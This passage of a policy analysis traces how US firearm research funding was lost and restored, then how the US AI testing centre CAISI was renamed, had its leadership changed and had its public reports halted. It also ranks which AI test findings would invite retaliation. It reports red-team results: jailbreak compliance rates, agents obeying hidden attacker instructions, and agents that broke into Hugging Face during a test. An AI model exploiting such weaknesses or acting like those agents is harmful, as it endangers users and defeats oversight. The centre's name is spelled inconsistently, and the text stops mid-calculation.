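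| Period | New founders | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1991–2000 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 2001–2010 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 2011–2020 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 2021–November 2023 | 12 | About 4 |

On these figures, the loss of CDC's money stopped the rate of newcomers from growing but did not reduce it, and the rate nearly doubled before the money returned. The damage to training was clearer, as only 35 percent of the people founders had supervised went on to supervise a newcomer themselves. Wiebe found 24 researchers in the third generation, most of whom had appeared in the previous five years.

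Wiebe started from prominent authors he knew of and added their co-authors, so he will have missed some people, especially those who left the field early. A senior author isn't always a mentor. Recent arrivals haven't had time to train anyone, so 35 percent is too low as a forecast.

Individual researchers describe larger losses. Garen Wintemute's programme at the University of California, Davis, shrank from about 12 people to four, and those who remained turned to simple studies of existing data because they couldn't afford to collect their own. Frederick Rivara, a co-author of the 1993 study of guns in the home, said his group stopped studying firearm injuries altogether. Wintemute said in 2021 that it would be "another five to 10 years" before the field had enough experienced researchers, which would be between 2026 and 2031 (Corujo and DiMartino, 2021, *Decadeslong gap in gun violence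 research funding has lasting impact*).

By 2023 there were signs that he might be right. Cassandra Crifasi of Johns Hopkins told The Trace that about 60 researchers attended a firearm conference in 2018, and 700 attended one in 2023. The field had clearly grown, though not twelvefold, because the first conference was only about children and teenagers. Places that had kept a team together had an advantage in winning the money. The University of Michigan, which has one of the country's longest-running programmes, won 23 percent of it.

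CDC and NIH had still funded no studies of how guns move from legal sale to the black market, although leading researchers had named this a priority in 2018. The Tiahrt Amendment still keeps most of the detailed trace records from researchers, and the government destroys records of approved background checks within 24 hours. Crifasi also said that people were still anxious about the subject because "the winds of politics might change every handful of years".

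### The 2025 layoffs and two more budgets

After the politics changed again in 2025, the health department began laying off about 2,400 CDC employees on 1 April, including more than 200 at the injury centre (Stone, 2025, *The CDC staff in charge of injury prevention*). Estimates of the staff cuts in the centre's violence prevention division, which handled firearm research, range from about half (89 of 180 posts, according to The Spokesman-Review) to three-quarters (The Trace, cited in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Gun violence prevention efforts and research the Trump admin has targeted*).

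In June the department reinstated more than 460 CDC employees, but CIDRAP's *CDC reinstates hundreds of workers* doesn't list the injury centre among their units. During the October government shutdown the department laid off another 132 of the centre's workers, including a team that handled awards to academic researchers (Axios' *CDC purge hits 600 workers in key offices despite reversals* (2025)). An anonymous source told Axios in *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) that the centre had about 250 people left, down from roughly 700 at the start of the year. The law that ended the shutdown in November cancelled the layoffs made during it, but not the ones from April.

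The department said it was ending wasteful and duplicative work. The NRA's *No Fooling* (2025) welcomed the April layoffs and called the injury centre "anti-gun". But the layoffs also ended the centre's work on drowning, car crashes and child abuse, so hostility to gun research can't fully explain them.

Congress, meanwhile, kept funding firearm research. CT Mirror (2026) reported that the White House proposed eliminating the injury centre for FY2026, saying that states could do its work more effectively. The House committee kept the centre but gave firearm research nothing, according to GIFFORDS's *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025). The Senate committee kept the research money, and the final law again gave CDC and NIH $12.5 million each, according to the AAMC, which represents medical schools.

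Stolberg (2026) reported in *Trump administration guts efforts to prevent gun violence, suppressing reports* that the administration had met grant obligations from the Biden years but had funded no new firearm research, and had never awarded $12.9 million that the previous administration announced in 2024. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House hearing that gun violence was "a law enforcement issue and not public health". The day after Stolberg asked for comment, the administration sent researchers notices about plans for future violence prevention studies, which didn't mention firearms.

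An appropriation for a named subject does not always secure the money for that subject. Congress usually specifies the firearm research money in text that accompanies the law. For FY2025 it passed a full-year stopgap. Shooting News Weekly's *Dems Very Concerned Their Gun Violence Research Slush Fund May Dry Up* reproduces a passage from The Trace in which James Mercy, who had led CDC's violence prevention division, warned beforehand that such a stopgap would let the administration redirect the money. After it passed, the White House budget office froze that year's funds. The office lifted the freeze on 20 August 2025, according to an unsigned article, *Senate and House Committees Reject Plan to Eliminate CDC Injury Center*. If that date is right, CDC's depleted staff had six weeks to award the money before the fiscal year ended.

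For FY2027 the House committee again proposed no money for firearm research at either agency. The *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, quotes the committee's reason, CDC's "historic avoidance of research into the crimes and fatalities prevented through self-defense". The committee could have addressed this by telling CDC to spend part of the $12.5 million on defensive gun use. Critics made a similar complaint in the 1990s, and it may be fair, but if the programme ends, CDC won't study defensive gun use either. The two chambers hadn't settled the matter by 8 December 2026.

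Other funders can't replace the federal money. The New Jersey Gun Violence Research Center, a state-supported centre at Rutgers University, raised its yearly awards from about $700,000 to $1.1 million and received far more applications than usual, according to its report *More competition for fewer dollars* (2026). The new total is about 4 percent of the federal $25 million.

### How other bodies recovered

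The table measures from the original harm to the point where the main thing lost came back.

| Case | Harm | Years to restoration | Restored | Not restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards | Director forced out, 1953 | Under 1 | The director | Its advice on battery additives |
| CDC's workplace safety institute | Mass layoffs, 2025 | Under 1 | Most posts | Months of interrupted work |
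| Experimental Lakes Area | Closure announced, 2012 | 2 | Whole-lake experiments, under a new operator | Most of the federal money |
| Chemical Safety Board | Shortage of members and a backlog, from 2020 | About 3½ | Overdue reports | A full board |
| Health agency attacked in 1995 | Budget cut | About 4 | Budget | Its own guidelines for doctors |
| Canada's long-form census | Made voluntary, 2010 | 6 | The compulsory form | Comparable data for 2011 |
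| EPA | Staff losses from 2017 | About 7 | Roughly the number of staff | Much of the lost experience |
| Canadian scientists | Interview rules, 2006–07 | 8 to 9 | Permission to speak | Much of the trust, as of 2017 |
| US firearm research | CDC money removed, 1996 | 23 | Dedicated money | Data that nobody collected |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Closed, 1995 | Never | Some of its work, at GAO | The office |

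After it stopped producing guidelines, the health agency paid outside centres to review the evidence and left medical societies to decide what to recommend. Its budget passed the 1995 level by about 1999, the year Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The agency had $345.4 million in FY2026, but the House's FY2027 bill would abolish it on the grounds that other health bodies do similar work. COSSA lists four earlier House attempts to abolish it.

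Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million for this, but the Senate didn't agree. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO now does some of the old office's work, but it is an auditing agency and doesn't have the bipartisan board of legislators that the office had.

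EPA's staff fell to about 14,000 under the first Trump administration and recovered to about 16,000 by January 2025. Much of the growth came from the infrastructure and climate laws of 2021 and 2022, which gave the agency large grant programmes to run. A new grants manager doesn't replace a toxicologist who retired in 2018, so research capacity recovered less than total headcount.

The workplace safety institute is part of CDC, like the injury centre, and the 2025 layoffs hit it even harder, affecting about 90 percent of its staff. After a court challenge, the government revoked the layoff notices in January 2026, which let about 873 people return (UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*). Most of them had remained employed on administrative leave, so the institute could restart without recruiting from scratch.

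### What went with a faster recovery

In most of these cases, most of the recovery time was spent waiting for someone with the power to change the decision. Canada's long-form census was voluntary for more than five years, but a new government made it compulsory again the day after taking office, and the form was in use six months later. About 98 percent of the households that received it responded. Statistics Canada could restore it quickly because it had never stopped running a census and still had the staff and systems.

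A change of government preceded the recoveries at EPA and the Chemical Safety Board and both later Canadian recoveries. It isn't always enough, since Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2009 and 2010 but renewed the Dickey Amendment and didn't restore CDC's firearm money. It isn't always necessary either. The health agency regained its budget under the same Republican majorities that had cut it, and the lakes reopened while Harper was still in office.

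Disasters also only sometimes help programmes recover. The Parkland shooting led to the 2018 clarification within weeks and helped secure the 2019 funding. Congress refused a smaller request after the Sandy Hook shooting, which killed more people. The House had a Republican majority after Sandy Hook and a Democratic one by the time it approved the $25 million, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to Parkland. The mill accident in Longview led the House committee to restore the Chemical Safety Board's full budget within a week, perhaps because the board's work had no organised opponents there.

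Allies in industry helped the board survive long enough to clear its backlog. Firearm research faced industry opposition and took more than six times as long to recover. But the board had lost members and time, while the firearm programme had lost its entire budget, so industry support can explain only part of the difference in recovery time.

The Experimental Lakes Area was saved without a change of government when an outside institute took it over. The station was suited to this because the institute could use the same lakes and their records. But a new host's funding can also be threatened. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee tried to halve the budget of the Government Accountability Office, which had taken on the work of the Office of Technology Assessment.

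Ten cases can't settle which of these factors cause recovery, because the factors often occur together and the bodies that recovered fastest had usually lost the least. The sample also favours well-known bodies, since probably nobody wrote the history of a small laboratory that a government closed for good.

Several of the recoveries have already reversed. EPA lost its research office within five years of starting to rebuild, and layoffs hit the new firearm programme after the same amount of time. Canada did more to protect its gains. In 2017 Parliament removed the threat of jail from the census law, which had been the previous government's best argument against the compulsory form, and made it harder for a minister to overrule the chief statistician in private. The scientists' union negotiated contracts that give its members a right to speak, which a later government can't withdraw with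 a memo. However, the Liberals have governed ever since, so no hostile government has yet tested either change.

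## What has already happened to government AI testing bodies

Canadian statisticians and scientists got their new protections from a statute and a union contract, but no law sets out the duties of the main US body that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A commerce secretary can therefore rename it, move its staff or stop its reports without asking Congress. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency whose director lost and regained his job in a 1953 dispute over a battery additive. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute.

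### What CAISSI does and what it costs

CAISI's staff test AI models for abilities that matter to national security, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They need the company's consent to test an American model before its release. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models, so CAISI can test those without permission.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, credits the centre with some of the best technical talent in Washington but notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder also supports AI safety work.) A company that disliked a result could retaliate without involving the government by ending early access, though none has publicly done so.

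Congress gave the centre up to $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so its yearly funding is about:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer includes the loan in the US figure and reports that UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The two comparisons roughly agree, since $80 million is about 5.3 times the US total of $15 million with the loan.

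CAISI's appropriation hasn't fallen, so nobody has used the budget to punish it. The pressure has come through its leadership, its reports and its place in the government, all of which the executive controls.

### A withheld study and a planned layoff

The earliest known incident began before President Trump returned to office. In October 2024, as part of a wider NIST programme called ARIA, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to do it, but NIST never published the report. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College blog, adding that it was January 2025 and that readers could draw their own conclusions.

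The reason is less certain. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises reporting by WIRED, whose unnamed sources said that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. If so, the officials censored themselves without needing to be asked, based on a guess about what the new administration would dislike.

Their guess may have been only partly right. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called for much the same kind of testing, but it also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from the framework the researchers had used. A former NIST employee told WIRED that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too, so ordinary caution could explain part of the delay.

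In February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the cuts would fall on people still on probation, typically in their first year. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. But many people in the NIST office that handled semiconductor subsidies were also on probation, and the administration was making similar cuts across the government, which suggests that the cuts were indiscriminate.

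Elon Musk may have had a motive, which complicates this slightly. His team was leading the cuts, and his company xAI had not agreed to work with the institute, unlike the large AI companies that had. But nobody has shown that he took any interest in the institute, and in May 2026 xAI agreed to let it test models. The institute survived. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks before the reports.

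### The new name

The administration was openly hostile to the institute's original purpose. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

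Lutnick objected to an approach to AI and didn't mention any test result. This is standing hostility, unusually well documented because he expressed it on the record. It affected the work less than the new name suggests. Staff continued to test models and publish results, including CAISI's evaluation of a Chinese model in November 2025. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, so at that point the administration evidently valued at least some of its public findings.

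### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. After four days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

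In the unofficial account, reported by the Washington Post and cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to lift contract limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes how the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in February and a federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had done a poor job of talking to officials and appreciating its ideological differences with them.

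Burns had no time to produce a finding, so he can't have lost the job over one. Hostility to his former employer explains the timing much better. The administration could reasonably have objected that he would be testing a company he had only recently left, along with its competitors, but the department didn't make that argument in public. It also kept Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety, so having worked for a company the centre tests did not automatically disqualify someone.

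The removal may still affect later findings. Few people outside the AI companies know how to test the most advanced models, and a candidate from one of those companies now has to consider whether the White House might fall out with that company.

### The June order and the halt to publication

In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the department had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. Later that month the department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, and the reason is unknown. Nothing indicates that the agreements ended, and an official annoyed by a finding would not obviously gain anything from hiding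 a list of companies.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consultative role in designing that process.

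A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. It identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

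The reported reason was a growing fear that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The most prominent example was Anthropic's Mythos, which is so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. The concern is serious because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and which of its safeguards fail, perhaps before the company has fixed them. But this risk doesn't require a halt to all reports on models. CAISSI could publish its main conclusions and keep the methods secret, or wait until the company had repaired the problem.

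The halt also had at least one exception. On 23 July, the British and American testers released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model and discusses its weak safeguards. Secrecy would have achieved little, because the developer was about to let anyone download the model.

The assessment also placed Kimi K3 well behind the best American models, which raises the suspicion that officials allow only convenient results. One report is not enough to establish that, and a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, provides some evidence against it. The letter cites reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those findings would have suited the administration, which had specifically asked for them a year earlier.

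Rivalry between offices is another plausible explanation. Some officials told the Journal that the June order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the two were soon clashing. An official who wants to control AI testing has a reason to silence a competing unit whatever it finds. The choice of agencies doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the NSA has expertise in cyberattacks, but the administration gave CISA a leading role after cutting its staff by a third.

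The earlier tests for motive give mixed results. Like the House clause against lawsuits by GAO, the halt restricted a particular activity and saved little or no money. But GAO had already ruled against the administration, whereas nobody has identified a CAISI report that embarrassed anyone before June 2026. The administration had also encouraged the centre to publish until then, and the visible change was the arrival of Mythos. Security fears and competition between offices therefore seem more likely explanations than retaliation.

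A dispute later that month suggests officials were ignoring the centre more than punishing it. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days before. But Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which officials and business leaders with access to the president had fought over.

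The halt has made any future retaliation harder to detect. If CAISSI privately told the White House that a favoured company's model was dangerous, and the people who tested it lost their jobs a month later, outsiders would see the dismissals but not the finding, so they couldn't compare the dates.

### An acting director and a new chain of command

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. The administration gave no reason (NDTV, *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*). A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department's April statement called Fall the centre's "next Director" and did not describe the appointment as temporary, although an announcement might well leave that out. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House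 had ousted Fall, but elsewhere it says that he resigned.

Fall may have had other reasons to leave. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, his unit had lost its public reports, and the White House did not name it among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. None of this connects his departure to a test result. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but they had not done so by 8 November.

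That autumn the centre got its third name. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems.

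The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The Information's sources included at least one serving White House official, so the two reports probably don't rely on the same people. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

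Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The second argument has some support, because Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISSI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and pointed out that people who can test AI models earn far more in private companies. The White House also writes the budget request, so a supporter there could help the centre get funding.

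But Congress sets the appropriation, and lawmakers from both parties were already willing to raise it. The centre would also move closer to Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop its reports. An informal arrangement is particularly hard to oversee because there may be no order or memo for a congressional committee to request.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources | Likeliest explanation |
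|---|---|---|---|
| NIST study withheld, about January 2025 | The report never appeared | Officials feared a conflict with the new administration | Self-censorship |
| Planned layoffs, February 2025 | No official comment | Up to 500 NIST jobs at risk | Government-wide cut to new staff |
| New name, June 2025 | Lutnick's statement | Nothing needed | Standing hostility |
| Burns replaced, April 2026 | The replacement | White House objected to his time at Anthropic | Hostility to Anthropic |
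| Agreements taken offline, May 2026 | The removal | Nothing | Unknown |
| Reports halted, June 2026 | No official confirmation | The instruction and its security reason | Security fears and rivalry |
| Fall resigns, July 2026 | The resignation | The post was always temporary | Unknown |
| Reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | No official confirmation | The arrangement | A wish for closer control |

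No public evidence ties any of these events to a particular finding by CAISI. The withheld NIST study is the closest case because it contained findings, but the sources say it was withheld out of fear of the new administration's general attitude, not anger at a result.

### Who has defended CAISSI

The first prominent objection to the halt came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. On 30 June he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published tests help American developers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models, and he welcomed the NSA's involvement. He accused nobody of suppressing anything (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so an administration that wants to compete with China can accept his argument without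 admitting a mistake.

In a more confrontational letter on 13 August, Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted web pages and the halt to reports. Like Lofgren with her requests to EPA, Khanna can't compel an answer until the Democrats take over the House in January.

OpenAI called for a stronger CAISSI about a week before the halt became public, much as the chemical industry had defended the Chemical Safety Board. OpenAI may support the centre that tests its products because CAISSI can't fine it or block a release, and a government test may reassure customers. That support could weaken if the centre gained such powers.

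The House bill to put the centre into law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has had no open opposition so far. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year for FY2027 to FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both favoured more money. The bill would only permit the spending, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the funds.

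*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists committee approval as the bill's latest step. If the bill isn't law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

A statute would make CAISSI harder to abolish by memo and might help it recruit. It wouldn't necessarily keep the testers together, since EPA broke up its research office despite a law requiring a long-term research programme. It also wouldn't restart the public reports unless it required the centre to publish them.

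The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISSI out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. A move would change which officials could interfere, but the president can dismiss the heads of those departments too.

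### UK AISI and other institutes

UK AISI also has no statutory basis and can't force a company to hand over a model. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could restrict it as easily as Lutnick could restrict CAISI. The British government has already changed the institute's remit once. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation.

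The British institute's political position is nevertheless much stronger. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer found that the institute's work feeds into regulation and that it has partners elsewhere in government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISSI.

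UK AISI was also still publishing test results in July 2026, after CAISI had reportedly received the order to stop. British officials face the same risk that a report might help an attacker, and they evidently believe they can manage it without halting publication altogether. Their example shows that testers can work closely with a head of government and still publish. But UK AISI mostly tests models from American and Chinese companies, so its findings have seldom threatened a British minister, and nobody knows how the government would react if one did.

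Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than CAISSI receives. South Korea provided for its institute in the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, so the institute has a basis in law, unlike CAISSI and UK AISI.

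## Which AI findings would most likely provoke retaliation

Nobody has shown that a government punished an AI testing body for a particular finding, so any forecast has to rest on older disputes over guns, back surgery, a battery additive, missile defence and jobs figures.

### What made the older findings dangerous

Reporting a finding was riskier if the finding hurt an organised group. Spine surgeons and gun owners had groups in Washington that could ask Congress to cut an agency's funding. The risk was also higher if the finding contradicted a leader's public statements, as the July 2025 jobs report did, or got in the way of a leader's flagship programme, as testing threatened to do with the Golden Dome missile defence system.

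Bad timing made retaliation worse, as when the guideline against early back surgery came out in December 1994, weeks before a new majority took over Congress and began looking for agencies to close. Dismissal was an easy response when there was one official to blame, such as Allen Astin in 1953 or Erika McEntarfer in 2025. Bodies also suffered when few outsiders benefited from their work. The Office of Technology Assessment closed with only legislators to defend it, while the Chemical Safety Board has had help from the industry it investigates.

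The table scores five cases on these six features, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. The last row is a comparison case, the Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report on the Texas City refinery explosion, which led to no known retaliation.

| Case | Organised loser | Leader's claim | Flagship programme | Bad timing | One official | Few allies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
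| Battery additive, 1953 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Guns in the home, 1993 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Back surgery, 1994 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Plan to test Golden Dome, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Jobs report, 2025 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Texas City refinery, 2007 (no retaliation) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are crude. They treat all six features as equally important, which nobody has established, and anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended. Someone who believed that the Texas City report led to the later attempts to abolish the board would probably have scored it higher than 1.

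The individual scores are more useful because they help predict what form retaliation would take. Lobbies that had lost money or standing went to Congress, which took a year or more to cut funding. The jobs report hurt no lobby, but it embarrassed a president who had one person to blame, and he fired her the same day. When testing threatened a flagship programme, the defence secretary cut the testing office's staff.

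### Six kinds of AI finding

The same features can be scored for findings that an AI testing body might report. These scores assume an American body and the current administration.

| Finding | Organised loser | Leader's claim | Flagship programme | Bad timing | One official | Few allies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading domestic model is too dangerous to release yet | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
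| A military or government AI system fails | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| A foreign model matches domestic ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A favoured company's model is politically biased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Companies break voluntary commitments | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A foreign model is insecure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A finding that a domestic model is too dangerous to release is the most likely to provoke retaliation, partly because of timing. Testers see a new model in the last weeks before its launch, so bad news nearly always arrives when the company is trying to meet a launch date and beat its rivals. The developer would have powerful allies, but the testers might have some too. In 2026 the administration itself blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary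 Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A warning about a model could therefore please one office and infuriate another, depending on whose model it is.

A finding that a military or government system fails has the closest precedent, the cut to the Pentagon's weapons testers. CAISI may soon be in a similar position, because NIST lists an agreement under which the centre will help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI before federal departments use it. A bad result there would embarrass both the officials who chose the system and the company that sold it. If the system were secret, the soldiers or civil servants relying on it might never learn that testers had found a problem.

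Evidence that a foreign model had caught up would contradict the administration's claims of American dominance. It would also suggest that export controls on advanced chips weren't working. But supporters of tougher controls would quote the same result, and American companies could use it to ask for government help. Officials who disliked the finding would probably want to delay or reword the report and have little reason to retaliate against the people who wrote it.

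Whether a finding of political bias provokes retaliation would depend on the direction of the bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are free of ideological bias, so a finding that a company's model leaned left might be welcome. A finding that an ally's model favoured the president would not be. Testers probably won't look for political bias, though, which would leave governments with no such findings to retaliate against. Britain has taken bias out of its institute's remit, and the US administration told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework.

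A finding that companies had broken their voluntary commitments would hurt several of them at once, along with any minister who had defended a voluntary system. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended one in evidence to Parliament in July 2026 without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face during a test. Committee chair Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). It would be hard for him to say yes if a government body formally found that a company had broken one.

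No U.S. senator represents a Chinese developer whose model is found to be insecure, and the finding helps the developer's American competitors. The score is 1 because the report could come out just before a summit or trade deal.

| Finding | Likely objector | Likely lever | Risk of retaliation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model too dangerous | Its developer, and officials who want fast growth | Secrecy; a new director; loss of early access | High | Medium |
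| Government system fails | The department that bought it, and its contractor | Secrecy; fewer staff | High | Medium |
| Foreign model matches domestic ones | Officials who defend export controls | A delayed or edited report | Moderate | Low |
| Favoured company's model is biased | The company's owner and the White House | A narrower remit; dismissal | Moderate | Low |
| Companies break commitments | The companies, and ministers who trusted them | Loss of access | Moderate | Low |
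| Foreign model insecure | Diplomats, occasionally | Silence for a few months | Very low | High |

"High" here means high compared with the other findings. It doesn't mean that retaliation is more likely than not.

### The published tests of Chinese models

The centre has published enough about Chinese models to test the bottom of this ranking. In September 2025, when it was still called CAISI, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek lagged on performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12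 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey hidden instructions from an attacker.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the evaluation groundbreaking and said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His praise fits the prediction for a finding that a foreign model is insecure. It also put a leader's public claim on record, which later findings could contradict.

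The next reports were less flattering. In December 2025 CAISI described Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind older American models on cyberattack and software tasks. The model was heavily censored in Chinese, where its answers matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with only 7 percent in English.

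On 1 May 2026 CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro. To compare models across many tests, the centre used a method from school examinations, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance that a model solves a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the scale the centre publishes, each 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were better by a factor of:

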